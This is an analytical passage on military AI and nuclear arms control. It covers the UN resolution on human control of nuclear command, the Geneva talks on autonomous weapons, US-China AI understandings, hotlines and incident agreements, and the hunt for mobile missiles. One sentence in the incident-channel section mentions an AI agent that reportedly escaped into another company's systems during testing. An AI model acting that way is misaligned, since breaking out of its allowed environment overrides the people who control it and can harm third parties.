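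The seventh paragraph notes the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control and urges other states to make similar ones. The eighth notes that France and the United Kingdom have a long-standing policy of their own. The ninth says that AI could help with disarmament, for example by improving how parties to an agreement verify each other's compliance.

In the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. This is much broader than the Biden–Xi statement, which covers only the decision to use the weapons. Read literally, the demand includes warning sensors and communication links, much of which has been automatic for decades. The resolution does not define control or oversight, so it is unclear whether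 a radar that raises an alarm without human input would comply.

In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that these systems will remain under human control and will not independently start decisions on nuclear use. It also asks that the policies put this principle into practice and that states tell relevant forums how they do so. States would report voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", which lets each government choose what to reveal. The four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT could argue that the request does not apply to them, since they are not "nuclear-weapon states" as the treaty defines the term.

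The third paragraph stresses the urgent need to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums. The fourth puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate pointed out when presenting the draft that the resolution creates no new body and costs nothing. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security for the Assembly.

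Some supporters thought these compromises had gone too far. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition to win over the nuclear-armed states, which rejected the text anyway. Switzerland also voted for the resolution, but said the text did not address what is special about human control in the nuclear field. It abstained on the paragraph about technical failures, which in its view confused the risks of AI with those of digital systems in general.

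### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

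Russia called the resolution premature. Its delegate said that states have no agreed definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations. Russia also objected to separating nuclear command from the wider question of strategic stability. The objection about definitions is a fair criticism of the first operative paragraph. But the third paragraph, which Russia also voted against, asks states to develop the common understandings that Russia says are missing.

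The French, British and American governments jointly explained their votes in France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), saying that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also repeated their commitment to human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Their complaint is partly right, since the resolution mentions only benefits for disarmament and for reducing risk in support of it, and omits the possibility that better software might spot a false alarm sooner. But Australia and Japan had the same reservation, and Australia voted in favour while Japan abstained. The complaint is a weak reason for voting against a principle that the three governments say they already follow. Eight months later, the Trump administration cancelled the Biden-era guidance that had turned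 this principle into an instruction to American agencies.

China abstained, but its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS. Pakistan argued that the resolution ignored dangers beyond nuclear command, as well as differences in how states run their command systems and what they disclose about them. The first objection deserves attention from the resolution's supporters, because a rival's tracking software could threaten a small arsenal even if people made every launch decision on both sides. India said that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

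Analysts disagree about how much the resolution achieved. RSIS reads the nuclear-armed states' opposition as an attempt to prevent the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Both could be right, but voting against a non-binding resolution has few consequences, so the opposition is weak evidence that the resolution worries anyone.

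The subject was due to return to the Assembly in the autumn of 2026. By early December, there was no public sign that states had voted on a second nuclear text. They had voted again on autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts support at 163 votes, almost the same as the 164 a similar resolution received in December 2025.

### Why the United States changed its vote

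The Assembly also adopted a broader Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It encourages states to address the opportunities and risks at every level from national to global, and it set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise the talks for the Assembly's autumn session. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. Britain and France, which had opposed the nuclear resolution, neither opposed this one nor abstained.

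The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote After the vote*, the American delegation said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegation feared that the resolution could lead to a global regime that centrally controlled a critical technology and American forces. It said such a regime would violate national sovereignty and hold back innovation, and called the American military the "gold standard" for using AI. It welcomed discussion with other countries outside the UN.

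Three days of informal talks impose no controls, so the objection makes sense only as a prediction about where the talks might lead. Some supporters of the talks want them to lead to binding rules. The main difference between the two votes was the change of administration in Washington, which supporters of binding law can cite as an example of how easily a government withdraws political support for a norm. However, a government this opposed to UN rules would also be unlikely to join a treaty.

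### Consensus in Geneva

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The consensus rule is meant to make military powers more willing to negotiate, since nobody can outvote them, and the rules they accept apply to the armies that matter most. In 1995, before any army had widely used lasers designed to blind people, the parties agreed on a protocol banning them, which China, Russia and the United States all joined.

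Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

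The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. By the middle of the week, 98 states wanted a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. Russia was still holding up the talks on the last scheduled day, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026).

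The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but the parties did not commit to making it binding. Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view the outcome pessimistically. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

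The parties now have a definition and a date, which they lacked a year earlier. But the central dispute is unchanged, and Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

### Treaties without the major powers

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as they have done before. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to write a ban themselves, and they signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway led a similar process that produced a 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In 2017 a UN conference that worked by majority vote adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Opponents say that treaties without the most heavily armed states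 change little, and the record of these three is mixed.

The mine ban changed the most. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost disappeared. Britain and France, both nuclear-armed, joined. The United States stayed out but used almost no anti-personnel mines for more than two decades after 1997. It may have had little military need for them, so the treaty may not fully explain this restraint. Russia also stayed out, and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

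Russia's conduct has now weakened commitment to the treaty among its members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave, citing their defence needs and Russia's war (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not allow, and a member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. These cases damage the claim that states keep to binding law under pressures that would lead them to abandon voluntary standards, since the five states faced the kind of competition that treaties are supposed to withstand. But the five were a small minority of more than 160 members, and they left only after three years of full-scale war nearby. In December 2025, 159 states still voted for the Assembly's resolution supporting the treaty, and only Russia voted against.

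The cluster munitions treaty has had limited influence on the states outside it. Britain and France joined and destroyed their stocks, and the last American manufacturer stopped production in 2016. Yet in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, where Russia was already using its own. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025.

The nuclear prohibition treaty had 74 parties and 95 signatories by October 2025, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined, and none had given up a warhead because of it. France, Britain and the United States say the treaty does not change their obligations or contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that can bind even states that never signed a treaty. India says it is not bound, while Israel and Pakistan also reject any contribution to customary law. A state that keeps objecting to a new customary rule can usually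 avoid being bound by it, so these statements may be only legal precautions.

Such treaties seem to work best when members have large stockpiles to destroy and their armies can do without the weapons. Anti-personnel mines met both conditions for most states in 1997. Autonomous weapons are becoming more useful, which makes a ban harder to sustain. Advocates reply that governments should act before armies come to depend on them. Activists cited by Newsday say that armies in some conflicts have used drones that choose their own targets, but not yet widely.

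The objection is weaker for autonomous weapons than for nuclear command. Dozens of countries can build or buy armed drones, so a treaty among the 98 states would restrict real weapons even if Russia and the United States did not join. Only nine states have nuclear forces, and a treaty that none of them joined would not restrict any nuclear command system.

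## The case for limited agreements between nuclear rivals

Nuclear-armed states could agree to limit their own command systems even while they reject wider treaties. Supporters of this approach want rivals to identify a few dangers that benefit neither side, such as a software fault that looks like an attack, and agree on how to deal with them. They do not expect rivals to trust each other or stop competing.

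### What enemies have in common

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made the classic version of this argument in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that would make war less likely, limit the damage if it came, or reduce the cost of preparing for it. This definition covers both treaties and unwritten understandings in which each side holds back because the other does. It does not require arsenals to shrink. If two states replaced exposed bombers with hidden submarines and both became less nervous, that could count as arms control even if the number of warheads rose.

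The argument for limited agreements depends on the fact that both sides can lose in a nuclear confrontation. Washington and Moscow wanted opposite things in Berlin, but an accidental war there would have been a disaster for both, so each had an interest in the other's restraint. An American general might hope that Soviet radars would fail in a war, but in a crisis he should want them to work well enough to distinguish a missile from a meteor.

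Schelling's work on brinkmanship suggests that if a government wins crises by frightening its opponent, it may not want to remove all the danger, because the danger gives it leverage. Rivals therefore have the strongest shared interest in reducing risks that neither side can use for bargaining.

American policy in November 2026 combined cooperation with competition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had nothing to do with competition. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

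### Which rules can hold without enforcement

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to follow a rule or break it. The table gives made-up results for two rules. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each pair.

| Choices | Rule: software may not launch nuclear weapons | Rule: a cap on useful military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the rule | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only A breaks it | 7, 6 | 13, 2 |
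| Only B breaks it | 6, 7 | 2, 13 |
| Both break it | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

A does better by following the launch rule whatever B does (10 rather than 7 if B follows it, 6 rather than 3 if B does not). Software that might start a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner as well as its target, and a state with a secure second strike gains little from using it. B is in the same position, so neither state needs an inspector to make it comply.

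The cap on useful AI is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by breaking the cap whether B follows it (13 against 10) or breaks it (5 against 2). B faces the same choice, so both states break the cap and end up with 5, although both would prefer 10. Software that finds mobile launchers or speeds up conventional targeting is closer to this case, because it gives its owner a military advantage.

Repeated dealings can make the cap hold if each state expects the other to abandon it permanently after discovering a breach. Suppose the states choose each year whether to comply, and a breach comes to light after one year. With these numbers, cheating benefits a state only if it values next year's results at less than 37.5 percent of this year's. If cheating can stay hidden for three years, the threshold rises to about 72 percent. Whether a cap holds therefore depends heavily on how quickly rivals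 can detect a breach.

The launch rule is less secure than the table suggests, because some states worry more than others about losing their leaders in a first strike. Suppose both states would want to automate if the other did, so that each gets 8 instead of 3 when both break the rule. With these numbers, following the rule is best only if the chance that the rival also follows it is above 40 percent. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A credible statement or a look at the rival's procedures could raise a state's confidence above that threshold, even without any punishment for cheating. But if a state is so afraid for its leaders that it prefers automation whatever its rival does, as North Korea might be, the rule will not hold by itself.

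Most real proposals fall between the two columns. A confident nuclear power gives up almost nothing by accepting a ban on automated launch. It would give up more by accepting a rule on the software used to warn and advise its leaders, since good software of this kind is useful. Governments are therefore likely to promise the narrow ban on automated launch first, and their joint statements mostly fit this pattern.

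### The promises of 2022 and 2024

The exception is the working paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to the 2022 NPT review conference. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Here, as in that year's American posture review, "informing" appears to cover warning and advice. But the three countries are allies, so none of them gained any reassurance about a rival.

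Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This was the first such statement between nuclear rivals. It would still allow a Chinese or American general to rely on a trained model to report whether missiles were coming.

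### Two accounts of the September and November meetings

The next step began with economic officials in September 2026, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and the American side proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The White House published the American list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI together, and they are almost identical except for the name of the technology.

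Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American account of what they agreed comes mainly from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
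| Next exchange (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
| Military action (Shenzhen) | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | No mention |

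"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list does not mention any such agreement. The choice of name could cause trouble if officials have to decide which incidents they must report. Beijing might count a fault in a simple targeting program as an AI incident, while an American official might reserve "SI incidents" for the most advanced models.

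The September lists also show how differently governments can use the phrase "strategic stability". China's begins with an agreement to build a "relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and goes on to tariffs, drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Used this way, the phrase is much closer to good relations in general than to the absence of a reason to strike first. The item most relevant to a military crisis comes at the end, where the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

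The accounts of Shenzhen differ more seriously. Bessent described an agreement about military decisions, but Xinhua reported only Xi's general call for human control. China may regard the military point as included in that call, or Bessent may have presented a conversation as a commitment. Bessent's wording is also ambiguous, because a rule for "any" military decision is far stricter than one for "major" military actions. The stricter rule would seem to forbid a ship's automatic defences from shooting down a missile without human approval, which neither navy is likely to accept. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump also warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*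 (2026).

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent authorities", as the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the exchange. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials or said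 that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Rules for encounters between machines

Lonergan argues that the September agreements should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since they limit nobody's AI and have no enforcement or verification. Several such measures date from the Cold War, and supporters of rules for autonomous weapons most often want to copy the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

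In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at one another. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required both navies to keep clear of each other's ships, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at them. They also had to give several days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. Officers reported incidents through naval attachés, and delegations met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, so neither navy had to give up an advantage.

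Serious naval incidents became less common after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, and the annual meetings it required continued even when relations were bad. The agreement was less useful against deliberate harassment. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

Horowitz and Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement in 2021. Under the 1972 rules, two captains could signal each other and guess at each other's intentions. If a Chinese patrol vessel met the US Navy's armed drone boat from the earlier example, which has no captain aboard, the Chinese crew could not know whether its operator had ordered a sudden turn or whether the boat was responding to their movements or malfunctioning.

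An agreement could require a naval drone to transmit a signal identifying it as uncrewed, stay a minimum distance from the other side's ships, and keep its weapons pointed away from them. The navy that owns the drone could name a duty officer whom the other navy can call, and accept responsibility for whatever the drone does. The two sides would compare their records of any incident at a regular meeting. The rules would cover behaviour that a ship's crew can observe, so neither side would have to hand over source code.

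These rules would also have to specify whether a state may treat an uncrewed vehicle more roughly than a crewed one. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, forcing the Americans to bring it down in the water. Neither incident led to fighting, perhaps partly because nobody died. But if commanders come to see drones as safe to harass, encounters may become more frequent, and some drones will carry weapons and software that controls when they defend themselves.

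An incidents agreement has a good chance of lasting because a navy gives up little by following it. It would be harder to apply in wartime, when both sides would want their drones to be hard to identify.

### Telling a rival about an accident

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after important messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teleprinter link, which gave each side a written text to translate and think about. President Johnson used it on 8 June 1967, after Israel attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*. He told Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. He did not need an answer, because the message itself gave the Soviet military a harmless explanation for the alarming flights it could see on radar.

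A 1971 agreement between the two countries is even closer to what people now propose for AI. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date and seems to cover software that interferes with a radar network.

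Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a dedicated hotline between the American and Chinese militaries for AI incidents. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the kind of incident he has in mind, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious network activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. Over the hotline, the first government could say that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

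The channel announced in September could serve this purpose, but the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident. EconoTimes notes that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A low threshold would produce many trivial reports, each revealing something about the sender's failures, while a high one might exclude the most useful early signs. In a commentary on the dialogue, Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into another company's systems during testing. If an American agent escaped into a Chinese network, Chinese officials would want to hear about it within minutes, but its developer might not yet have told the US government.

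A government that attacked deliberately would also claim that the attack was an accident. To be believed, a government would need to do something that a deliberate attacker would avoid, such as shutting down the program that caused the attack at once or giving the other side the technical details needed to block it. The two countries could agree on those steps in advance, even if they never reveal how their systems work.

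In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude from past cases that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and each get something they want. But the maritime talks did not prevent a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft from colliding in 2001, and China cancelled a round in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The talks resumed in 2024.

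### Keeping AI away from nuclear command

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Jiang published paired proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems autonomously. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

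Both proposals restrict who may start such an attack, and a president could still order one. A complete ban on attacking NC3 would do more for crisis stability, because it would address the fear that a rival might cut leaders off from their weapons. It would also require governments to give up more. American early-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so China would lose a useful target in a war over Taiwan if it promised not to attack them. The ban might also tempt each side to run more of its conventional operations through protected networks. Sisson's version is easier to accept because it rules out only attacks that no government ordered, which neither side has reason to want.

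The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations is a precedent for protecting specific targets. Since 1992 the two countries have exchanged lists of these installations every January, even in years when they were close to war. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material, but not military command posts. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India used autonomous weapons against infrastructure related to nuclear weapons in the 2025 war. If so, the agreement does not cover the targets that now matter most.

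Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, would start by having the main nuclear-armed states formally commit to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. For example, a warning program could display its conclusions to an officer but have no connection to the network that carries launch orders. Each country could build its own barriers and use the talks to compare methods.

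He also proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they reduce the risks, with independent audits. Some of this information is already public. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. A useful report would have to be more specific, perhaps stating whether trained models help assess an attack and what officers do when a model's output conflicts with radar data. Governments could disclose that without revealing how to deceive the model. They would find audits much harder to accept, since an auditor who can judge whether a warning system is safe may also learn how to blind it.

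Perry World House thinks the speed of AI development is a smaller threat to lasting agreements than people often claim, because armed forces adopt new technology much more slowly than companies invent it. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, since the standards and testing methods are partly public and an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The centre has launched a project to find measures that China, different American leaders and other nuclear powers might accept. Its argument about slow adoption is convincing for nuclear command, where equipment can stay in service for decades, but weaker for drones, because armies in Ukraine have sometimes changed drone software within weeks.

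### Are the promises too cheap?

Critics say that a promise to do what one already intended changes nothing. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally that states mostly comply with treaties partly because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. The launch rule in the table is an extreme case, since both states would follow it without an agreement. Nobody has identified a weapon or command system that China or the United States changed because of the 2024 statement.

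A promise that is easy to make can still matter in the assurance game, where each state wants to hold back but doubts that the other will. The promise can reduce that doubt only if it is clear enough for a rival to notice a change of policy. The Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings do not repeat the 2024 language about nuclear weapons, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen refers sometimes to "any" decisions and sometimes to "major" ones. Jiang's suggestion that the two countries agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" would make their promises clearer. He warns that without one, both could use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

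It is also unclear who would do this work. Finance officials prepared the September agreement, and American responsibility for AI in national security is spread across several departments. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. Tsinghua CISS warns that rivalry may overshadow the dialogue unless both governments bring their policies closer to their stated aims. The criticism that such promises are easy to make therefore seems fair, given how little they have achieved so far. It is less persuasive as a reason to stop, because the next steps, such as a shared definition and a staffed incident channel, would require little of either government.

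### Unanswered calls

The standard argument against relying on a hotline is that Chinese defence officials refused a call from their American counterparts in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, thinks the problem is systemic. Junior Chinese officers have little freedom to act, and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". That would be too slow for the incidents that worry Sisson and Jiang, in which leaders have only minutes to act.

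India and Pakistan had hotlines and a 2007 agreement on nuclear weapons accidents when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody. India publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had received no immediate warning. The hotlines played no part in Pakistan's decision not to retaliate.

These failures are a stronger argument against channels that require a conversation than against simple notices. After an incident with a balloon or a stray missile, an official from the responsible state who picks up the phone may have to answer embarrassing questions. A notice in an agreed format needs only an authorized sender and someone to read it. Leaders could authorize duty officers in advance to send notices about a short list of events. Given what Freeman describes, it is doubtful that Xi would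 let junior officers admit a fault to Washington. A channel will probably help most with incidents that develop over hours, and a state that expects to have only minutes should not count on it.

### The missing states

The US-Chinese understandings do not include Russia, although it and the United States have by far the largest nuclear arsenals. Nor do they include India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. Kimball complains that since New START expired, the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

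How much the absence of other states matters depends on the rule. A cap on military AI that covered only China and the United States would be fragile, because each would also worry about falling behind Russia. An incidents agreement is useful to any two states whose forces meet, even if nobody else joins. After the 1972 US-Soviet agreement had worked for some years, Britain, West Germany, France and other NATO members signed similar ones with Moscow. India and Pakistan could extend their existing agreements to cover drones or attacks on command posts without waiting for the United States and China.

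North Korea is the hardest case for limited agreements because it may gain more from automation than from restraint, and its rivals have little to offer that would change this. An agreement between the United States and China would not reduce the danger from North Korean automation.

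## Whether AI can find and destroy hidden nuclear forces

Supporters and opponents of technological superiority both tend to assume that better sensors and software could expose a rival's hidden missiles and submarines. If they are wrong, a lead in AI matters less to the nuclear balance than they think.

### The claim that hiding no longer works

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining the ability of states to hide and protect their arsenals. Their case is clearest for missile silos. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90 percent in 2017. The main reasons were better missile guidance and more exact knowledge of the submarine's position. Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear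 Chess with North Korea* (2017), which described the study shortly before it was published, put the recent figure at 80 percent.

The brief gives 200 silos as an example of a large arsenal that an attacker could now plausibly destroy. The table shows how many silos would survive on average if each warhead succeeded or failed independently.

| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two warheads each |
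|---|---|---|
| 9% | 182 | 166 |
| 80% | 40 | 8 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 |

The owner could still launch on warning, and the figures do not apply to weapons that an attacker has to find first. Lieber and Press concede that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", though they think better sensors are making it easier. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had no technically valid basis for extending their argument to American missile submarines.

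*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, examines the problem of finding hidden nuclear forces. It begins with the 1950s, when many analysts at RAND wrongly believed that the United States could not attack Soviet bombers on the ground because it did not know where the bases were. The Air Force already knew a great deal from Project Wringer, which had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. From 1960, satellites photographed the whole country.

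Long and Green think that scholars later made the same mistake about mobile weapons. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its road-mobile SS-25 missile, a presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. That was ambitious for the time, but it could still have left a quarter to half of the missiles. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

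### From a radio signal to a wreck

To destroy a mobile missile, an attacker has to detect it, identify it, track it, strike before it moves away, and confirm the result.

A mobile missile launcher may first be detected through its crew's radio calls. An SS-25 launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and the people in the convoy may need to talk to one another. Satellites can locate the source of a radio signal by comparing when it reaches each of them, but only to within an area several kilometres wide. Another sensor then has to distinguish the launcher from other vehicles, such as timber lorries. An imaging satellite in low orbit passes out of view within minutes, so tracking the launcher requires many satellites or a drone that can stay overhead.

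The strike takes time as well. According to Long and Green, a 1988 analysis found that the Air Force could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. The missiles would then fly for about half an hour. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 28 kilometres away by the time they landed. The attacker would have to correct the missiles' aim in flight, fire from closer range, or spread nuclear warheads over every stretch of road the launcher could have reached. It would then have to check whether the wreck was a launcher or a decoy soon enough to strike again.

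Small failures at each step add up. If detection, identification, tracking and striking each succeed 95 percent of the time, about 19 of 100 launchers survive on average. At 99 percent each, about four survive, and even one may be enough to deter, as the earlier surviving-missile calculation showed. Horowitz adds that the attacker must track all the launchers at once, across a large country whose forces are trying to hide.

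### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq had roughly 36 mobile launchers and fired 88 Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition controlled the air and flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile forces, yet analysts could not confirm after the war that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Aircrews and special forces had reported destroying about 100. The US Department of Defense cites an Air Force survey which concluded that most of these, and possibly all, were decoys or other vehicles that looked like Scuds on the sensors.

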